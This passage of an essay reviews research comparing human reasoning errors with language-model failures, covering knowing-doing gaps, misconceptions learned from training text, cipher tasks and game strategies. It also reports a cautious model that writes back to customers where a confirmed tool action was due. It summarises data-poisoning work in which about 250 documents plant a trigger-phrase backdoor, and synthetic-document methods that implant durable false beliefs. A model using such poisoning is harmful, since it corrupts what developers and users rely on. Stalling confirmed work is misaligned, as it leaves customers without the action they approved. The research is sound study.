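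Collecting facts is less useful when no explicit rule connects them to an action. In a simulated household where an agent has to find, clean and put away objects, listing the relevant facts improved Jev's choices by only 5 points, while stating the next subgoal, such as fetching a particular object, improved them by 16. Jev identified the next subgoal correctly only two thirds of the time, so much of its difficulty came from lacking a plan, which is closer to missing knowledge than to failing to use it.

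### What written reasoning changes

Most of these failures come from models that answer at once, and written reasoning removes some of them. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an external tool and asked them whether a tool was needed. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 43 percentage points. In the version trained to reason, the difference was 2 points.

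GPT-6.1, the only reasoning model that Li and colleagues tested, chose correctly in 92.8 percent of the rule problems when given only the history. In 60 of the 86 problems it got wrong, it also got at least one of the four relevant factual questions wrong. Adding its own answers to the prompt made no difference, because they repeated its misreadings. Reasoning had apparently given it the step that Jev lacked, and most of its remaining errors came from misreading the facts.

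Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a smaller reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers to estimate from the network's internal activity where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

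belief-action gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the action taken

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. For positions the classifiers hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact cell 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterward, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer representation of its position. Reasoning seems to have strengthened the connection between what the model represented and what it did.

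The measurement is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new actions before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore be error in the estimated values. Three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined are clearer. In each, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its way, but still chose to move in that direction.

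They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six switches. So a fact that comes up in the second half may have little effect on the action, even if the model states it correctly.

### Declining to commit

Some models reach the right option in their reasoning and then don't choose it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. Most of the decisions came from clinical guidelines and the rest from published case reports. A program checked whether the right next step appeared in the model's reasoning and whether the final decision was correct. The share of items where the right step appeared in the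 reasoning but not in the decision ranged from 3.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1 percent for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

Unused knowledge would account for only a small part of the models' failures. Qwen 3.6-Plus got about 31 percent of all items fully right, so unused knowledge would account for roughly 13 percent of the items it did not get fully right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the figure is about 4 percent. Even these estimates may be too high, because a model can mention a treatment without judging it to be the best one. The models often listed two or three acceptable treatments, including the right one, and then asked for more information.

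The gap was largest in cautious models, but a smaller gap didn't mean better decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest score on the guideline items. Both Gemini and GPT-5.5 acted when they should have waited, or chose a treatment too early, in about 21 percent of these items, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other seven models. Instructing a cautious model to commit might close the gap by making it act too early more often.

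GPT-6.1 also erred toward caution in Li and colleagues' customer-service tasks. When the right next step was to use a tool, often to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead 16.7 percent of the time. Four faster models did this between 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. But when writing back was the right step, GPT-6.1 was more accurate than those models.

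Such a model may have learned the rule and correctly identified that it applies, but still require more certainty before acting. This makes the failure more like a high threshold for answering than any stage in learning a rule.

### Training on decisions

Practice moves people along Stanovich's continuum, and training on decisions might do the same for models. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma 2 models on the bandit game, rewarding them according to the payouts that followed their written reasoning. Both models then lost less to bad choices. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. When its history contained few repetitions, it also copied the most frequent action 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent.

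Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they didn't repeat the test that had revealed the gap. They had run that test on the 27-billion-parameter model, while their main training results are for the two smaller models. The trained models played better, but that could be because they got into the habit of exploring more, not because they acted more often on what they calculated.

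Other versions of the training support this explanation. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent, so the ordinary payouts had rewarded exploration too little. Training on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule made the smallest model play about as well as the rule, whether or not the example games included the calculations. The model that saw only actions learned to follow the rule without writing it out, which resembles the last row of the continuum, where the right answer comes automatically. But the model was tested on the same kind of game, so the result doesn't show that it would recognize other situations that call for exploration, as a person who has really learned the rule should.

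Researchers have also tried to bring out unused knowledge by editing a network's internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The model's answers flagged 45 percent of the hazards. Yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity would rate a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98 percent of the time. The most successful edit to that activity corrected 24 percent of the missed hazards but made the model miss 6 percent of those it had flagged before.

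The classifier's score may overstate the model's knowledge. A physician invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would still correctly rank about 83 percent of pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case. The edits may therefore have achieved little partly because the model had less knowledge to bring out.

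## Whether training text passes on false beliefs

A language model can learn bad rules as well as fail to apply good ones. Web text contains a lot of superstition, fraud, propaganda and common misconceptions, which Stanovich would call contaminated mindware in a person. Such beliefs often spread among people because they promise a benefit or are hard to test. A model can learn them regardless of these features, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text whether or not the text is true.

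Suppose that in 70 percent of the training sentences that begin "If you break a mirror," the writer goes on to predict seven years of bad luck, and in the rest the writer describes broken glass. If the model gives the superstition a probability of q, its average loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is:

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. If a model gave the superstition a probability of 5 percent because the superstition is false, its loss would be 2.11, so training would push that probability up toward 70 percent.

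The model can lower its loss further by inferring who is writing. Suppose folklore sites and physics textbooks are equally common, and the superstition follows 95 percent of the time on the sites and 5 percent of the time in the textbooks. A model that ignores the source can't get its loss below 0.69, while one that recognizes the source can reach 0.20. Pretraining therefore also teaches a model which kinds of writer hold which beliefs.

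### Misconceptions in early and recent models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. GPT-3 repeated one such misconception when it answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 percent of the 250 questions they answered.

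Larger models generally did worse on questions that involved common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, which suggests that they had learned people's mistakes as well as facts.

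The scoring accounts for part of the pattern, because an evasive answer such as "no comment" counted as true and small models gave more uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, which they couldn't evade. The 58 percent doesn't show how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in general, because Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that it consistently got right.

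The trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was probably close to human performance at choosing between a true answer and a false one. Even models without post-training now seem to improve with size. This may be because larger models are better at recognizing when a question calls for a careful writer's answer. Post-training also helps, since chat models do much better on these questions than pretrained models of similar general ability.

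*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach human performance on the two-choice version, but it also shows that the test is easy to game. A simple classifier that never saw the questions could tell true answers from false ones 69 percent of the time, mostly by counting negative words. This works because the true answer to a question about a misconception often contains "no" or "not." The questions have also been public since 2021, so models may have learned the answers from their training text. A high score now is therefore weaker evidence that a model is truthful than a low score in 2021 was that a model was untruthful.

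Chatbots still repeat many newer falsehoods. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims about topics in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Pretraining may have little to do with this, because a chatbot that looks up a recent claim can repeat a false report it finds. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that chatbots had gained web access and begun declining fewer questions, and that both changes helped them on some prompts but also spread misinformation.

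### Reproducing a belief and holding it

A model that can defend a belief convincingly may not do so without being told to. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Several leading models could shift people's beliefs substantially in either direction, so their arguments reflected their instructions. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, although it could very probably have produced the arguments for them.

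One hypothesis is that models keep different writers' beliefs separate by learning each writer's persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one writer's documents. A model that infers the persona can predict the text better. On this hypothesis, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training builds the assistant from fragments of them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites evidence that models internally represent whether a statement is true, as well as what they and others believe. A model may therefore have learned that many people fear broken mirrors without treating the fear as justified.

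If this is right, misconceptions in the training text matter mainly when post-training builds them into the assistant, which can happen unintentionally. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training small open models on reactions that someone with a particular belief might have. Versions of Gemma-4-E4B that learned to see themselves as worthless were 6.9 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than versions that learned to see themselves as worthy. For two other pairs of beliefs, the difference was under 2 points. Several other measures, such as confidence, depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative, so some of the training's effects resembled a general mood more than a specific belief.

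Questionnaire results are less clear. The models tested in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) moderately agreed that the truth is hidden from the public and that nothing happens by coincidence, but tended to reject beliefs about UFOs. They also moderately agreed with statements in favor of open-minded thinking. What a model endorses on a questionnaire may have little effect on how it handles a real question.

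### How deeply a model can hold a false fact

A better test is to give a model a false belief and see how the model uses it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false claim for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and continued training Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

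A model that had learned the higher temperature used it in direct answers, and also when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. For most of the false facts, models kept the belief both when warned that they had just learned something false and when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. When the researchers only put the false fact in the prompt, models also used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. This contrast is some of the clearest evidence that going along with a claim differs from believing it.

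The researchers also implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens, which had almost no effect on its belief in them. In one response, it acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. Models rarely changed a view they had reached early in their chain of thought. People with contaminated mindware can have a similar problem.

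Models believed implausible claims less deeply. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell true statements from implanted falsehoods using the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed those about plausible recent events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the synthetic documents may leave other traces in the model's activity.

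In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt, and then tested it on new ones. The share of answers to simple questions that relied on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt, and words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its internal activity. Those words were not prominent in the trained model, but it gave up its false beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did.

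Training on a single fact also made these models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

Both methods use many documents that all support the same story. On the web, corrections usually appear alongside a popular misconception, and a model can learn who believes each side. Implanting facts shows that training text can change a model's beliefs, but a typical web page probably has less effect.

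### How few documents can change behavior

A tiny share of the training text can sometimes change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

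It doesn't follow that 250 web pages could make a model believe vaccines are dangerous. Nothing contradicted the harmful documents, since ordinary text doesn't show what should follow an unusual phrase. A false claim about vaccines would have to outweigh many accurate documents, so the number of false documents needed might well grow with the size of the corpus. False beliefs about obscure subjects are more of a concern, because there may be little accurate text to contradict them.

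### The "brain rot" experiment

Poor text might also damage how a model reasons. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* with posts from Twitter, now X, using two definitions of junk. Under the first, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. For the second, GPT-4o-mini labeled conspiracy theories, misinformation, clickbait and superficial posts as junk. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76 percent of the time.

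They continued pretraining four small models on about 1.2 million tokens of each kind of post, for three passes, and then briefly instruction-tuned each one. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and the reasoning model Qwen3 4B. The table shows Llama's scores out of 100 after training on several kinds of text, with junk by the first definition. The model could write out its reasoning on the science questions, the long-text tasks mostly involved finding information, and a higher risk score means the model complied more with harmful requests.

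| Text used for further training | Science questions | Long-text tasks | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| General web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts did the most harm, but training on general web text alone produced about half of the fall on science questions, so much of that damage came from the extra training itself. The fall on long-text tasks is better evidence that junk does harm, since general web text hardly lowered those scores. Llama was also the most sensitive model overall. It scored 15 points lower on science questions after junk than after control posts, compared with 4 to 7 points for the other three models.

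Much of the damage to reasoning consisted of skipped steps. After training on junk, Llama more often answered without any reasoning, as one might expect after it learned to write very short texts. Popular posts lowered science scores even when the researchers chose them without regard to length, so shortness wasn't the whole cause.

Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged models on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk text. The best repaired models still scored 17 points lower than the original on science questions and 9 points lower on long-text tasks. Training on more web text helped less, unsurprisingly, since it had lowered the scores of an undamaged model. Larger or better-chosen training sets might have repaired more.

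None of these tests measured false beliefs. The experiment is closer to teaching a person bad habits of thought than to teaching them a conspiracy theory. The results suggest that false content was not the main problem, because short, popular posts generally did more harm than junk by the second definition, which included misinformation.

Continued training on one kind of text also differs from ordinary pretraining, which mixes posts with books, code and much else. Llama did about as well when 20 percent of the posts were junk as when none were. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality pretraining text and even benefit from some of it. Training only on junk encourages a model to use that style everywhere, but a model that also sees other text can learn junk as one style among many.

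### Removing text before training

Filtering pretraining text clearly changes what models know. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text of models of various sizes. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match the medical performance of an unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes similar filtering that used a list of terms and a classifier to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of open models.

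Beliefs are harder to filter than topics. A classifier can recognize medical text by its vocabulary, but a page that debunks a vaccine myth uses much the same words as one that spreads it. Removing both would leave the model unable to correct a user who believes the myth.

Adding text may be more practical than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined how training text about AI affects models' later behavior. After the researchers added synthetic documents that portrayed AI positively, removing existing discussion of AI as well brought little further improvement, and sometimes none. The study looked at models' behavior rather than their beliefs about the world, and none of these three experiments tested whether removing false claims from the training text led the model to believe fewer of them.

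### What people and models can do about their sources

Models don't feel the fear or hope that makes some beliefs attractive to people, but they can learn those beliefs from what people write. People write more posts about a rumor when it is frightening, so the rumor appears more often in training text taken from the web.

A model also takes in far more text than any person could read, which exposes it to more falsehoods but also to more corrections. Someone whose friends all believe in astrology may never come across a good argument against it, while a model trained on a broad corpus almost certainly has. People can choose more reliable sources, though they often choose ones they agree with. A model can't choose its pretraining text, so the quality of its sources depends on its developers. Developers can search the whole corpus for a claim and count how often it appears, which nobody can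 do with everything a person has read and heard.

### Text written by models

Models now write much of the new text on the web, so errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. Xing and colleagues cite research on model collapse, in which models trained on model-written text lose what was rare in the original data. Suppose a correction to some myth appears in one of every 1,000 documents on the subject, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the correction. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents would have no example of it. Rare misconceptions could disappear in the same way, so the effect favors common beliefs over uncommon ones, whether or not they are true. Keeping older human text in the corpus prevents a complete loss.

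Developers also train models on model-written text deliberately, as with Qwen 2.5, and can check the text first. But if they check it with a model similar to the one that wrote it, that model may have the same misconceptions and miss the errors.

Models can also affect the web through what people write after talking to them. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts after their conversations. Conversations arguing against a theory made these posts considerably more accurate, while conversations promoting one had little effect. If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, their posts may add more corrections than conspiracy theories to future training text.

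## Whether training mismatch works like evolutionary mismatch

Learning to predict training text could leave a model with habits that cause errors in other tasks, even if everything in the text were true. This would resemble evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that suited one environment causes errors in another. The psychologist John Anderson argued that the problem a mind solves depends on its goal, its environment and its computational limits. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a mismatch can arise in any of the three. Human backs hurt partly because the spine evolved for a different goal, walking on four legs. The taste for sweet and fatty food causes trouble because the environment changed. The blind spot in each eye comes from a limit in how the eye is built.

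The analogy with language models looks like this:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the system | Natural selection | Training |
| What it was shaped to do | Reproduce | Predict the next token |
| Original environment | Ancestral surroundings | Training text |
| Present environment | Modern life | Deployment (use by the public) |
| Time needed to adapt | Many generations | Often weeks |

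Besides speed, the two kinds of mismatch differ in that developers can search a model's training text, while we mostly have to guess what our ancestors' surroundings were like. The training text also already describes the modern world. Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 2 write classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their ingredients, and these resembled real datasets in difficulty and in how few features mattered. A model's mismatch therefore comes less from changes in the world than from differences between what people write and what users ask for.

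### Common and rare ciphers

The best-known evidence comes from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding a message means moving each letter back the same number of places. The same method works for all 25 shifts, but web text contains some shifts far more often than others. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example for explaining the idea.

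McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 sentences from news articles encoded in each shift cipher. The prompt named the shift and included a decoded example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It got about half right with a shift of 13, and fewer than 3 percent with any of the remaining shifts. A shift of 2 is barely harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain these differences. GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English. With a shift of 12, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

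Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Spell a word from a list of words | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

(The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) Sorting numbers served as a control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 was right 82 percent of the time for ascending order and 80 percent for descending, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

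The evidence is correlational because McCoy and colleagues didn't change what any model learned from. They estimated frequencies from a public collection of web text, since OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4's training data. Frequency and accuracy also don't match perfectly. A shift of 13 is the most common in that collection, but GPT-4 decoded another shift more accurately. The researchers also asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, so the results show which tasks were harder for GPT-4 but don't establish that it couldn't do them.

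### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

GPT-4 also did worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text. With a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51 percent for ordinary sentences to 13 percent for jumbled ones. In one case, it changed "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users." McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

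Only one answer fits a coded message, so how common that answer is shouldn't matter, but it does because a network learns the cipher imprecisely. Suppose the network gives the first term a value of 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.01 for a similar but wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the network will favor the wrong sentence by about 11 to 1. If it had learned the cipher perfectly, the 0.01 would be zero and the network would rule out the wrong sentence.

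This second effect is the closer parallel to evolutionary mismatch. Favoring probable text makes a model good at prediction, but it becomes a fault when the task calls for an improbable answer. The failure with a shift of 2 may just come from a lack of practice, which is closer to a weakly learned rule in Stanovich's account.

### After training in reasoning

In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview and found that its accuracy at decoding still depended heavily on how probable the answer was. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The model correctly spelled words from second letters 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for first letters.

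A remaining difference might not show in scores so near the maximum, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i," o1-preview was again clearly better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less probable sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Even on the original versions, it used far more tokens for the rare cipher and the second-letter task than for their common counterparts, although its accuracy was almost the same. On the other three tasks, token use hardly differed. Reasoning therefore seems to have partly compensated for the mismatch through extra computation, without removing it.

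These results are now dated. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports a newer test of ciphers, though its models are also out of date. The test covered all 25 shifts, with 25 seven-letter words for each, and the models were prompted to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44 percent of the words, GPT-4o 80 percent, and o3-mini at high effort 98.4 percent. A model that could decode only the three common shifts would have scored 12 percent. o3-mini made only ten errors in 625 words, so it can't have failed on rare shifts in general. But all the words were ones to which a language model assigns high probability, so the test can't show whether improbable answers were still a problem.

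### Unfamiliar material in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the details consistent so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were less accurate on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented details. The models rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the real article, so they weren't simply reciting what they remembered.

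The difficulty may not lie in reasoning, because GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 percentage points both on reasoning questions and on questions that only required finding a stated fact. When the article was invented but the correct answer matched the original, the model lost about 3 points on reasoning questions and 2 on finding facts. That fits the idea that an unfamiliar answer causes more trouble than an unfamiliar question, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. The real articles may also have been easier because the model could use facts it already knew to catch its own misreadings.

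Models do seem to recite what they have learned when a new rule contradicts an old one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with rules that conflicted with what they knew. Accuracy fell from 75 to 41 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64 to 36 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The two studies may differ because a model can recite the familiar version of an altered rule but has nothing to recite about an invented company.

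The largest effect in a strong model comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in different programming languages. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in rare languages was 11.2 percent. This comparison is less clean than the one between ciphers, because rare languages are often awkward by design and an experienced programmer would struggle with them too.

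Agents can sometimes get around the difficulty. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that write programs to generate or manipulate other programs, which presumably lets them do most of the work in a language they know well. The performance of the six agents tested differed much more on the rare languages than on mainstream coding tests, so you can't tell from a high score on familiar tasks how well an agent handles unfamiliar ones.

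These studies suggest that familiarity still matters in some reasoning models of 2026, but none of them tested the leading models of late 2026. They also don't show whether those models still favor probable answers in tasks like the ciphers, where probability should be irrelevant.

### Distinctions that training doesn't require

A model can also predict its training text as well as possible and still fail at the task it is used for. Dalla Riva (2026) proves a version of this in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. Suppose an edible mushroom and a poisonous one are equally common, and nothing in the training text depends on which is which. A model that treats them as the same predicts the text as well as one that distinguishes them. If users then ask whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the first model can do no better than give each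 answer a probability of 50 percent.

A model may also fail to learn distinctions that rarely matter in training. If one in 1,000 training passages depended completely on the difference between the mushrooms, learning it would lower the average prediction loss by only about 0.0007. Dalla Riva shows that a system penalized for complexity should drop the distinctions that improve prediction least relative to the complexity they add. It is uncertain whether ordinary training works this way, because Dalla Riva adds the penalty explicitly in the proof.

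If a model responds identically to two situations in every possible context, no prompt can make it tell them apart, but further training can. This is almost true by definition, but it suggests a test. If a model succeeds once it is allowed to reason, without anyone supplying the missing information, it must already have learned the distinction. GPT-4o, for example, scored 80 percent on ciphers with a prompt that included little more than a brief description of the task.

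Dalla Riva tested the theory on tiny models. One set was trained on computer code with the brackets removed from some share of the text. With all the brackets removed, the model couldn't tell correctly bracketed code from code with the brackets scrambled. When 10 percent of the code kept its brackets, the model predicted the correct code clearly better than the scrambled code, and the difference grew as that share rose. The failure without any brackets is unsurprising, but the experiment changes only the supposed cause, which the cipher studies don't do. Large models are trained on so much text that they probably lack few distinctions entirely, and weak distinctions are likely the more common problem.

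### Habits that suit one opponent

On Gigerenzer's view, a simple strategy is rational when it fits the environment, so a reasoner has to change strategy when the environment changes. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared how people and models adapt their strategies in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 50 rounds, repeated three times, against two simple programs that followed a fixed habit about 80 percent of the time after a win or a loss.

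One program repeated its move after winning and, after losing, switched to the move that would beat its own last one. The other repeated its move after losing and, after winning, switched to the move that its last one beats. If the first program has just beaten your rock with paper, it will probably play paper again, so your best move is scissors. In the same situation, the second program will probably play rock, so your best move is paper.

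| The program's habit | Your best move after losing with rock | People's wins minus losses | Models' wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a win | Scissors | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Repeat after a loss | Paper | +6.4 | −6.4 |

After losing with rock, the models tended to play scissors against both programs. That is the best reply to one program and the worst to the other, which explains much of the difference in results. Against the program that repeated its losing moves, people correctly became over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move, while the models hardly changed.

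Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Against the program that repeated its losing moves, DeepSeek-R1 did worst, losing on average 20 more rounds than it won, while Claude 3.7 finished slightly ahead. Each pairing played only three games, so the results for individual models are uncertain. The prompts supplied the recent history of play, and if that left out earlier rounds, the models had less chance than people to spot a pattern.

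The same study included the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation makes more sense when the players are likely to meet again. When the chance of another round rose from 50 to 75 percent, people's cooperation rate rose from 27 to 38 percent, while the models' rate stayed at about 38 percent.

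The two Claude models also seemed to react to wording. Across all six models, cooperation averaged 33 percent when they were told that the chance of another round was zero, but only 16 percent when they were told that there would be one round, which amounts to the same thing. The Claude models account for this difference, since the other four averaged about 9 percent in both conditions, much like people. All six models are now old, and the study can't show whether their habits came from pretraining or post-training. It does show that a model can follow a human-like rule of thumb without the human tendency to drop it when it stops working.

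### Training for one goal and use for another

Stanovich and West also described a conflict between what spreads genes and what a person wants. The closest parallel in AI is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while its user wants a correct answer. McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model that solves math problems as a next-word predictor that someone is using for math.

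The parallel is incomplete because when a model gives a probable but wrong answer, the user is worse off, not the model. The parallel would be exact only if the model had goals of its own that its training objective worked against, and wrong answers to ciphers are no evidence that it has such goals.

The human case does suggest that an objective can help explain where a habit came from without being something the model pursues. Evolution gave people particular desires, such as for sex and sweet food, that used to spread their genes, rather than a general wish to spread them. Similarly, training keeps whatever changes to the network lower the loss, but the resulting model need not aim to lower it, and the loss no longer affects the weights once they are fixed.

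Models also face more than one kind of selection. Dalla Riva distinguishes the text a model learns to predict from the tests, customers and developers that determine which models stay in use and become the basis for new ones. For example, keeping a long argument consistent may have little effect on predicting the next word but a large effect on whether people keep using the model. Post-training can add some of these demands to the training objective, which may bring it closer to the user's goal. Human evolution has no stage in which someone checks whether people are getting what they want.

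### How far training resembles evolution

The strongest argument for the analogy is that it predicted a result few people would have guessed, that a model could handle shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this reasoning as a standard method from cognitive science, in which researchers work out what problem a system has to solve and derive its likely behavior from that.

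One objection is that a training run is more like one person's learning than like evolution. Evolution selects among many individuals, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. Dalla Riva therefore treats training as the development of an organism, and whole models as the things that compete and leave descendants. On this view, GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 2 is more like a habit formed by years of reading one kind of text than like an inherited taste for sugar. People acquire such habits too, like the German students who turned natural frequencies back into probabilities.

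Even selection among whole models only loosely resembles biological evolution. Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, but engineers look for failures and design changes to fix them. Laboratories also copy one another's methods, whereas animals mostly inherit their traits from their parents. Dalla Riva argues that such differences may only speed up adaptation, unless they also change what counts as success. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that the commercial market for models meets the conditions of the theory.

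McCoy and colleagues caution that in biology, explaining a trait by its purpose can be incomplete or misleading. Some of a model's errors may come from the network's design or from how text is divided into tokens. They also left post-training out of their 2023 analysis, assuming that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer. The results for o1-preview weaken that assumption, since this model was also trained on reasoning and did far better on rare tasks.

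Researchers could directly test whether mismatch causes such errors by training two models that differ only in that one sees many more messages encoded with a shift of 2, then comparing them on that cipher and on shifts that neither had practiced. If the extra messages improved performance only on the shift of 2, they would have removed the mismatch for that shift and left it in place elsewhere.

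## Whether training rewards act like human motives

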